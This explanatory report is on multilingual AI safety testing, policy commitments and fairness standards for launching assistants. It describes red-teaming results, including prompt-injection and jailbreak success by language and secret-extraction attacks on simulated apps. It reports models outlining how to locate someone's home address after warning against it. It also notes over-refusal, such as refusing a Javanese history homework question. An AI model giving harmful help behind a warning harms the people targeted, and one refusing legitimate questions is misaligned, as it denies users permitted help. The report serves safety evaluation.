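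The French results show how an average can hide such differences. French and English were only about one percentage point apart overall, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injections.

English did worse than other languages on privacy. Its rate of acceptable answers was about 8% below that of the best-scoring language for one model and about 14% below for the other, though its gap with a typical language was smaller. A common failure in English was to give a warning and then help anyway. For example, one response to a question about how to find someone's home address from an internet address described this as a breach of privacy and then outlined how to do it.

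In one privacy case, the models refused a Telugu request for a named pupil's exam results, but they refused in English. When the same request was made in English, one of them asked for more details about the pupil. More than 75% of one model's replies to Telugu prompts were in English, as were 62% of the replies to one set of Japanese prompts. One model replied to Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. The exercise therefore measured how models respond to prompts in these languages, not whether they can write a safe answer in them.

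### What the judge missed

The judge and the native speakers disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on at most 5%. These percentages don't show which kind of mistake the judge made, but the Japanese team published a breakdown by kind for 400 prompts.

| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
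|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, missed by the judge | 85 | 74 |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers and never rejected an answer that people accepted. Used alone, it would have rated about 10% of Model 1's Japanese answers unacceptable, while people rated 20% unacceptable. The lack of false alarms is also uncertain, because the Japanese team notes that graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

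When the judge accepted a harmful answer, it was usually because the answer contained a warning. One user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a professional. The judge found this acceptable, but the human grader thought the detail and tone encouraged the user to go ahead.

The judge also missed polite refusals. In Farsi, it recognised a refusal only at the start of an answer, but Farsi answers often gave an explanation first, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem rude. Some answers offered a lawful alternative without saying no.

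### How far to trust the results

The main results come from one run per language, although trial runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results. Farsi and Telugu each had a single grader, so one person's standards could explain part of any gap between that language and the others. The testers also put each jailbreak in the same message as the system instructions it was meant to override. Finished products usually keep the two separate, so the attacks may have succeeded more often than they would against a finished product.

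The partners ran the tests before February 2025, so both models are now old, and they tested neither with the filters a product would have. In an earlier summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the partners acknowledged that they lacked standard grading rules and a way to control for subjective judgements. The results are more useful for improving tests than for choosing a model.

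The evidence for real differences between languages is still fairly good. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different labels, the partners traced over 80% of the cases to differences in the answers and the rest to differences between graders.

### Letting local experts choose the questions

The joint exercise used fixed prompts and had no category for bias, so it could miss harms that depend on local knowledge. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence asked people from nine Asian countries to find stereotypes in four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts took part in Singapore and 308 people took part online. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes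 the challenge as one of the largest public red-teaming exercises that outsiders have run on finished models.

The experts, who included linguists and sociologists, first met online to decide which prejudices mattered most in their countries. Indian participants added caste, and Vietnamese participants added prejudice against younger people, who receive less respect than their elders. During the challenge, the experts wrote as ordinary users would and earned more points for finding bias in fewer messages. If an answer seemed biased, they flagged it and explained why, and a trained grader accepted or rejected the claim.

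One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean men in prison, one for gambling, one for drunkenness and one for drugs. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. No sentence in the dialogue is offensive by itself, and a grader who didn't know Singapore's ethnic stereotypes would probably see nothing wrong. For 86.1% of the answers that graders accepted as biased, the participant had sent only one message.

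Graders accepted 49.2% of the claims participants made about English answers and 67.2% of those about answers in other languages. These figures, which IMDA calls success rates, don't measure how often the models gave biased answers, because they leave out the answers that participants didn't flag. A participant who sends 100 prompts, flags 10 answers and has 5 accepted gets a rate of 50%. So does one who sends 10 prompts, flags all the answers and has 5 accepted, although the second found bias ten times as often. Different graders also judged the English and non-English claims. IMDA suggests that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but while the challenge shows what kinds of bias exist, it can't show how much more common they are in Thai than in English.

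### Simulated apps that leaked secrets

A second challenge, in January 2026, counted attempts instead of claims. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract a hidden code from seven simulated apps. Each person attacked the apps in English and in a language of their own country, such as Burmese, Khmer or Lao. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded.

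| Kind of attack | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the aim behind unfamiliar wording | 48% | 59% |
| Changing characters or the format of text | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority or social custom | 38% | 26% |
| Wrapping the request in another task | 46% | 47% |

The gap between languages depended heavily on the kind of attack. Changing characters or formats worked more than twice as often outside English, while appeals to authority or custom worked less often. Vietnamese participants quickly found a method that worked in their own language, but it didn't work as well against Malay apps. Testing one Southeast Asian language is therefore a poor substitute for testing another.

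One participant tried 58 techniques and took more than an hour to extract the code from an app in English, but got it with a single simple question in Khmer, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). This may be an extreme case, and the participant could have benefited from practice if they did the English half first. The apps gave different responses to identical prompts, so a single failed attack does not show that an app is secure.

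### A standard test for comparing products

The Singapore challenges are hard to repeat exactly because the results depend on who takes part. AILuminate, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, is a standard test that developers and customers can use to compare models. It covers 12 kinds of harm and gives ratings such as "Good" and "Very Good". According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models received one of these two ratings in normal use, but every model tested became less safe when the prompts included jailbreaks.

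AILuminate is available in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Malay and Tamil. None of these eight is an African language. MLCommons acknowledges in *Expanding AILuminate* that most existing tests were built for English text. Its *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes a further test for harms specific to particular cultures, which will use images as well as text. The consortium planned to give researchers a first version in summer 2026.

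The three kinds of test would find different faults in the same assistant. If it resisted a prompt injection in English but not in Swahili, the joint exercise would reveal this, because it used the same attack in both languages. The Singapore experts would be more likely to notice the choice of names in the prison story. A customer could use AILuminate to see that a new version is less safe in French than the last one, which a one-off exercise or a competition can't show. None of the three covers Amharic, so they would all miss a failure that occurs only in that language.

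### What the developers' own organisation recommends

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published advice on multilingual testing, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The advice covers tests for whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but much of it applies to other harms. The Forum represents companies whose models would undergo such tests.

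The forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers, since no one can thoroughly test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Developers would choose a small group for full testing based on number of speakers, variety of language families and scripts, available resources, and where dangerous groups operate. A second group would get basic coverage. For low-resource languages, developers would set a minimum level of safety and fund research. Jailbreak tests should include more languages than other tests, because an attacker can use any language.

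Tiers are a reasonable response to limited staff, but they also suit the companies, which could test most languages lightly and still follow the advice. The forum doesn't say which languages belong in which tier or how safe a model must be to meet the minimum standard. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a developer has met that standard for Somali.

Other recommendations would make weak results harder to hide. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to report results by language, kind of harm and method of attack, rather than as a single overall score, and to report how often graders disagreed. It also wants them to check an LLM judge in each language before relying on it, and to test the model and the finished product separately. Two months later, Anthropic, one of its members, published safety results that combined seven languages into one average.

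Yong and colleagues use older results for ten languages to show how averages can mislead. The open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. An early version of ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2, 85.6 against 82.2, but it scored 62.6 in Bengali, its worst language, where PaLM 2 scored 78.1. PaLM 2's lowest score in any language was 70.1. A company that chose between the two by their averages would have picked the wrong model for Bengali speakers.

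For weapons and cyberattacks, the forum argues that testers should measure how much an assistant adds to what someone could already do, which depends on what that person could find without it. If instructions are easy to find on English websites but not on Burmese ones, the same answer may help a Burmese speaker more than an English speaker. Testers would need to check what a web search finds in each language, which adds work for people who are already scarce.

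### Staff, money and secrecy

IMDA describes human red-teaming and grading as "very resource-intensive" and is looking for ways to automate them. According to Mustafa and Wu, one project covering 28 languages paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. If graders earned the same and took three minutes per answer, one person would need about 70 hours to grade two models' answers to the joint exercise's 699 prompts, at a cost of $1,300 to $3,800. Using three graders per answer and running each prompt five times would raise the cost to between $20,000 and $57,000 per language.

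A large developer could easily afford this for dozens of languages, but a university department might struggle to pay for one. Specialists cost more. In the Rwandan health study, a doctor's assessment cost $9.17 per answer, and at that rate, grading the same number of health answers once would cost about $12,800.

Some tests need people with two rare skills, so money doesn't always solve the problem. Frontier Model Forum points out that testing whether an assistant helps with biological weapons requires someone who knows the biology and is fluent in the language. There may be very few such people for Lao, and export controls bar some from seeing the prompts. Work on less technical harms is easier to share. One hate speech project brought together more than 20 institutions to cover 15 African languages.

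Graders may have to read threats, abuse and descriptions of violence for hours, sometimes aimed at their own community. The forum advises planning for their safety and wellbeing from the start but gives little detail. In a language with only two or three trained graders, the same people see all the worst material, and a project may stall if one of them needs a break. Employers can limit daily hours, offer counselling and let people decline certain topics, but these measures require training more graders than the minimum.

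The partners in the joint exercise put their prompts online, so other researchers can correct the translations and repeat the test. But developers can also train on the prompts, deliberately or by accident, and a model may then refuse the familiar ones without becoming safer in general. Translation offers little protection, because a model that has learned the English original may recognise it in Malay. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly. Native speakers then have to write or check each new set, and outsiders have to trust that the hidden translations are good.

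## What companies owe the people they serve in other languages

If testing shows that an assistant gives more dangerous advice in Hausa than in English, whether its maker must act depends on the law, the company's promises and what fairness requires. So far, companies' promises address languages more directly than laws do, but nobody can enforce the promises.

### The New Delhi promise

India's technology minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at an international AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. AI companies promised to publish anonymised figures on how people use their products and to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations". According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), the second promise means working with governments and local groups on datasets, tests and expertise for underrepresented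 languages. Its stated aim is to make AI systems effective in different languages, cultures and everyday uses.

Effectiveness includes some of what makes an assistant safe, such as correct health advice, but not all of it. A company could keep this promise by testing farming advice in Marathi without checking whether its assistant refuses Marathi requests for help poisoning someone. According to IANS, companies that make the promise may also choose their own tools and methods and don't have to reach any particular score.

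Accounts differ on who signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts thirteen developers. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The minister called twelve people to the stage, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). The Asia Group's list includes no Chinese developers, although start-ups around the world build on Chinese open-weight models.

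The companies agreed to publish their usage figures by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but The Asia Group gives no deadline for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes as voluntary, so a company that did nothing would not have to disclose that. Governments at the summit issued a separate declaration, which Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticises for providing no way to track voluntary commitments. The declaration does not contain the word "safety", which Singh and colleagues counted 15 times in the declaration from the first summit, in 2023, and 14 and 6 times in the next two.

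Even so, some critics of the summit welcomed the language promise. In *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026), Open Future calls the promise about usage figures "problematic" but says the one about languages addresses a concrete problem. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, from civil society groups and universities, call the language promise "a massive step forward" in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026), but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise.

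At least one signatory, Anthropic, has published multilingual results since the summit. It gives exam scores for 14 languages besides English, including Yoruba, and The Asia Group reports that Anthropic is developing local tests with three Indian organisations. However, Anthropic's safety results are averages that include no low-resource language, and Google reports multilingual safety only as a change from its previous model. A Yoruba speaker cannot learn from either company's figures how often the assistant will give her a dangerous answer.

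Other promises could cover languages, though they were not written with that in mind. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to tell the public about their models' abilities, limitations and suitable uses (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Unreliable refusals in Somali are surely one of those limitations. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits, and an auditor could ask for results by language. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the pledge as a continuation of self-regulation in the United States.

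### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind assistants, must publish a summary of their training data, and the official template for it includes the data's languages. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Act sets no minimum level of safety for individual languages, including the EU's 24 official ones.

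A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act is binding either way. The code's safety chapter concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. A developer that tested for these only in English could miss an attack in another language, but the code sets no targets for individual languages. It also has little to do with everyday questions, such as a parent asking about a child's medicine.

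The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many AI medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must use data suited to the places and settings where people will use them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules. The rules would not automatically cover a general assistant that answers health questions, because the classification depends largely on what the developer intends the product for.

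The United States has a more specific rule, but it covers fewer organisations. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a 2024 rule, those programmes must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to care. A qualified human translator must review any machine translation they use for a text that is critical or technical, or where accuracy is essential. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language and revoked an older order on language access. That did not repeal the 2024 rule, though the health department could rewrite it.

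The rule deals with translation, but an assistant can write in a language without translating. If a hospital uses software to translate its English discharge instructions into Amharic, a person must check the result. If the hospital's chatbot writes the instructions directly in Amharic, that requirement may not apply, although the general duty to provide meaningful access still does. Neither duty normally applies when someone at home asks a general assistant for advice, because the company behind it isn't a federally funded health provider.

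Consumer protection law covers more products, but it mainly regulates what companies claim about them. In the United States, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission used this principle against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a lawyer's. A company that advertised an assistant as "safe in 50 languages" after testing it in only seven would be taking a similar risk. If the company said only that the assistant "speaks 50 languages", a regulator would have to argue that customers reasonably took this to mean the safeguards worked in all of them.

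EU law already recognises that a company can mislead customers by switching languages. If a trader deals with a customer in a language that isn't official where the trader is based, and promises after-sales service, it must warn the customer before the sale if that service will be available only in another language. The rule does not mention AI safeguards, but an assistant that converses in a customer's language while its filters work only in English creates a similar problem.

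The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large AI models goes further than these laws but is not binding. It recommends that governments require independent audits after a large-scale release, with published results broken down by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. Language would be easy to add, since an auditor can often identify it from the conversation.

### Equal rates

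A company that wanted to be fair to speakers of every language would first have to decide what fairness means. The simplest answer is that an assistant should make dangerous mistakes equally often in every language. One reason for this standard is that people don't choose their first language, and Amharic speakers who pay by the token already pay more than English speakers for the same answer. The standard is also easy to check. Lucas and colleagues suggest that developers publish each language's gap with English and the largest gap between any two languages tested.

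However, a company can also close a gap by making English worse. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. For example, Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety filters on standard English and 50 other varieties, such as White Zimbabwean English. The table shows how accurately the filters recognised harmful content.

| Method | Standard English | Average gap with the other varieties |
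|---|---|---|
| No examples | 82.8% | 15.7 points |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 67.7% | 1.8 points |

Adding examples removed most of the gap between standard English and the other varieties, but it didn't improve results for either. The average for the other varieties started at 67.1% and, if standard English was still ahead, fell to about 65.9%. A company that reported only the gap could present this as a great improvement.

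Supporters of equal rates can answer that a company should never close a gap by making any language less safe. In the same tests, training filters on the different varieties raised accuracy to 97.4% and left an overall gap of at most 0.2 points, so the filters became more equal without becoming less accurate. However, the rate at which they missed harmful content was still 5.6 to 6.4 points higher in six of the varieties, a difference not visible in the average.

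Whether equal rates are a good goal also depends on the language chosen for comparison. Some Grok models gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language tested, so matching their English performance would be a poor goal for Bengali.

### A safety floor

Another approach is to set a minimum level of safety for every supported language, whatever the level in English. A bad answer harms a mother whose child is badly dehydrated, whether or not an English speaker would have received a better one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests such a minimum for low-resource languages.

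The effect of a minimum safety standard depends on how high it is set. A company can easily meet a low standard and then stop improving its assistant's safety in that language. But if the standard is too high, the company may withdraw support for the language and leave its speakers with something worse. The company also has an interest in choosing a number it has already reached.

Governments or health services could set the minimum safety standard instead of the company, using outside evidence. For health questions, they might require the assistant to be at least as safe as a nurse on the local advice line. They could raise the standard as the assistant becomes safer in its best languages, for example by capping the rate of dangerous answers in any language at twice the English rate. They would also need to limit how often the assistant refuses acceptable questions.

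### Priority for those worst served

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that helping people matters more the worse off they are. On this view, a developer who could cut dangerous answers either from 1% to 0.9% in English or from 3% to 2.9% in Amharic should choose Amharic, even if both changes would help the same number of people. The view does not treat equality as a goal in itself, so it gives no reason to make answers in English worse.

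Real choices rarely involve equal numbers. Suppose the same budget could reduce dangerous answers from 3% to 2% in a language with 5 million health questions a year, or from 10% to 5% in a language with 100,000. The first option would prevent 50,000 dangerous answers a year and the second 5,000. A company that always helped the worst-served language first would choose the second and allow 45,000 more dangerous answers a year.

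Parfit's view gives extra weight to the worst off without ignoring everyone else, so it doesn't require that choice. If each answer prevented in the smaller language counted double, the totals would be 50,000 for the larger language and 10,000 for the smaller, and the larger would still come first. To put the smaller language first, the company would have to give each answer prevented in it more than ten times the weight. The weight is hard to choose, and a company that keeps it private could use it to justify almost any budget.

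### Honest notice

A company could also release the assistant and tell people where it is weak. Adults can then decide for themselves whether to use it, and some will reasonably prefer a flawed assistant to none. A notice is also cheap, and a company can write one in Amharic this week, while better Amharic training might take a year. Lucas and colleagues recommend that developers state in their published documentation where a model fails to meet a safety threshold.

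A warning that an assistant works better in English is of little use to someone with no alternative. If a mother reads no English and the nearest clinic is a day's walk away, the warning leaves her in the same danger and makes her responsible for accepting it. She is also unlikely to read a developer's technical documentation, and people soon stop noticing a disclaimer that appears on every screen.

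A better notice would name the danger and suggest something she can do. For example, it could state that the assistant has failed tests on children's medicines in Amharic, and include a working phone number for a health worker. A fluent speaker should write it in advance, because a model that is weak in Amharic may garble its own warning. Such a notice makes the other standards more useful, but it does not excuse a company for leaving a fault it could easily fix.

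### Whether to launch

The four standards lead to different decisions in this invented case. A health assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of its English answers and 3% of its answers in language X. Speakers of X who don't have the assistant are harmed in 5% of comparable cases. If we first assume that every dangerous answer leads to harm and no other answer does, the assistant would reduce the number of speakers of X harmed in 10,000 cases from 500 to 300.

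| Standard | If the 5% is known | If the 5% is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | Do not launch until X reaches 1%, and withdraw X if it is already available | The same |
| Fixed floor of 2% | Do not launch, or restrict the assistant to topics where it meets 2% | The same |
| Floor of "no worse than going without" | Launch | Cannot decide |
| Priority for the worst served | Launch, then improve X before English | Cannot decide, so find out |
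| Honest notice | Launch and tell users about the 3% | Launch and add that it may be worse than going without |

Requiring equal rates can widen the gap in harm between speakers of different languages. If the company withholds the assistant in X, 1% of English speakers and 5% of X speakers come to harm, a gap of 4 points. If it launches, the rate for X speakers falls to 3% and the gap to 2 points. Someone who cares about equality in people's health, rather than equality between a product's answers, should favour launching. The company could also meet the standard by letting the English rate rise to 3%, which would harm 200 more English speakers in every 10,000 cases and help nobody.

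Opponents of launching can point out that the company would cause the 300 harms but did not cause the 500, and many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. That is a good reason for the company to take more care and compensate people it injures, but a weaker reason to withhold something that would leave 200 fewer people harmed, especially if speakers of X understand the risk and want the assistant anyway. Drug regulators regularly approve medicines with serious side effects when patients would do worse without them, but they ask for evidence first.

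The evidence would have to cover more than the 3%. Some people will ignore good advice, or be unable to follow it because the clinic has no medicine. The share of users who come to harm is

harm with the assistant = 3% × h + 97% × g

where h is the chance of harm after a dangerous answer and g is the chance after any other answer. The simple version assumed that h was 100% and g was zero. If h stays at 100% but g is 1%, the total is 4.0%, and launching still helps. At 3%, the total is 5.9%, and launching makes things worse. The two options are equal when g is about 2.1%. If only half of the dangerous answers lead to harm, g can be as high as 3.6% before the assistant does more harm than good.

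The 5% is an average as well. Suppose half the speakers of X can phone a nurse and come to harm 1% of the time, while the other half have no help and come to harm 9% of the time. If everyone used the assistant instead, harms across 10,000 cases would fall from 450 to 150 among people with no help, but rise from 50 to 150 among those who could have phoned the nurse. Launching would prevent 200 harms overall but leave the second group worse off. The company should therefore direct users to the nurse where there is one.

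Restricting the assistant to safer topics can lead to more harm than launching it without restrictions. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 questions concern babies, pregnancy or doses, and these produce 240 of the 300 dangerous answers. If the assistant declined those 2,000 questions, the other 8,000 would still lead to 60 harms. If 5% of the people it turned away came to harm without help, that would add 100, for a total of 160. But urgent questions are often more dangerous to leave unanswered. If the rate were 15%, the total would be 360, compared with 300 without restrictions. A restriction works best when a nurse or an emergency line can take the questions the assistant declines.

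### When nobody knows the alternative

In languages with little text online, the 5% will often be unknown. Clinic records can't show what happens to people who never reach a clinic. A company that says any help must be better than none would therefore be guessing, and so would a cautious regulator who says no untested product should reach patients.

A trial could settle the question. Researchers could offer the assistant to some people with comparable problems, leave others with the help they already have, and count the harms in both groups. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 3% from 5% at the usual significance level, they would need

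people per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,500

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for that significance level and chance of success. Tracing 3,000 people is expensive but possible for a large company or a health ministry. If nobody can afford it, a small release with a nurse checking each answer before the user sees it would at least reveal the common mistakes.

Withdrawing an assistant is a different decision from never launching it, because by then people may rely on it and the health service may have closed the phone line it replaced. Going without the assistant could then be more dangerous than before the launch, so the original 5% would no longer be the right comparison. A company considering withdrawal should ask what its users would turn to now.

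### Who should act

No organisation has both the power to repair the model and the information to judge whether a launch would help. The developer controls the training data, the model's parameters and usually the first set of safety tests. A hospital or start-up that builds a service on the model chooses the system prompt, filters and emergency numbers, and knows more about its users and what they would do without the service.

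The developer should therefore test the model in each language and give business customers the results, and the hospital should test the finished service with the people who will use it. A small organisation may not be able to pay for thorough tests in several languages, but the developer's results would save it from repeating basic tests, so it could concentrate on the dangers of its own service. If it cannot afford even that, it should offer fewer languages or topics. A start-up that downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards takes on most of the responsibility.

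Governments can do things that others will not do alone. Lucas and colleagues want regulators to require safety reports broken down by language for widely used systems. The Frontier Model Forum says government AI safety institutes are well placed to bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities for the most sensitive tests. At the New Delhi summit, a working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tests and other resources for developing countries, which could help governments with few specialists. Governments are also responsible for many of the services, such as clinics, that reduce people's need for a risky assistant.

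Outsiders have to be able to check the results. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to let independent researchers test assistants without legal threats. Some companies already give researchers access but choose who gets it. Bhatia and colleagues accept that companies may decide which problems to fix first, as long as the companies regularly publish detailed results and tell the communities they consulted what has changed.

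### What "supported" should mean

Developers do not usually list the languages their models support, according to Lucas and colleagues. When they do, "supported" might mean that the menus are in Swahili, that the model scored well on a Swahili exam, or merely that it replies to Swahili messages. A customer choosing a model for a clinic cannot tell which of these the developer means.

Before a company advertises a language as supported, it should at least test the finished product for safety in that language and publish the results. Its filters and crisis referrals should work in that language, and users should be able to report a dangerous answer without writing in English. If the company has tested only general questions, it should say that the language is supported for general use but not for health advice.

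A strict definition of a supported language gives companies a reason to list fewer of them. A company could avoid every duty to Amharic speakers by calling the language unsupported, even while its assistant keeps answering thousands of them. The duty to test should therefore depend on use as well as advertising. Once an assistant has, say, 100,000 regular users in a language, they need the same protection whether or not the company advertises support for it.

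The other New Delhi promise could help. If companies broke down their usage figures by language, outsiders could see where an assistant was popular but untested. Low use would not prove low need, because people abandon an assistant that understands them badly. In languages with few users, a company could show a notice that it has not tested the assistant's safety, which would be better than blocking the language.

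### Speakers' part in deciding what counts as harm

All of these standards require someone to decide which answers are dangerous. Lucas and colleagues propose minimum protections everywhere against a few extreme harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for weapons. Communities would define harms that depend on local knowledge, such as caste slurs. This is a response to critics who see a single worldwide standard as cultural imperialism, because American companies would probably write most of it.

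Speakers can also identify questions that an assistant should answer. Lucas and colleagues write that GPT-5 refuses a Javanese student's question about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66 but answers it in English. However, the 2024 study they cite tested GPT-4, so it cannot show what GPT-5 does. Even so, a developer might easily classify such a question as a request for violent content, while a history teacher in Java would recognise it as homework.

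Bhatia and colleagues give the example of an American health test translated into an Indian language, which may include little about tuberculosis even though the disease is far more common in India than in the United States. Indian community health workers helped design a test called Samiksha, and told its developers which words patients use and how long they want answers to be. Bhatia and colleagues say companies often consult such people late and irregularly, and then don't explain what they did with the advice. A company should pay speakers for their time and tell them which suggestions it rejected.

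Deciding who represents a language is hard. A government may claim to speak for its citizens and define criticism of itself as harmful. Lucas and colleagues cite a finding that at least 22 countries require platforms to use automated moderation against speech the authorities dislike. Speakers also disagree among themselves, and a slur against one group may be ordinary conversation to another. Companies can reduce the risk by consulting several independent groups, including the people targeted by the harm, and by publishing disagreements as well as the majority's view.

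Lucas and colleagues argue that communities should be able to withhold their language data, or allow its use in research but not in commercial products. They point to Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, where the community kept control of its recordings. A refusal could leave a company without the data it needs to make its assistant safe in that language. The company should then stop advertising support for the language and warn people who use it anyway, but it should not collect the same material from the web instead.
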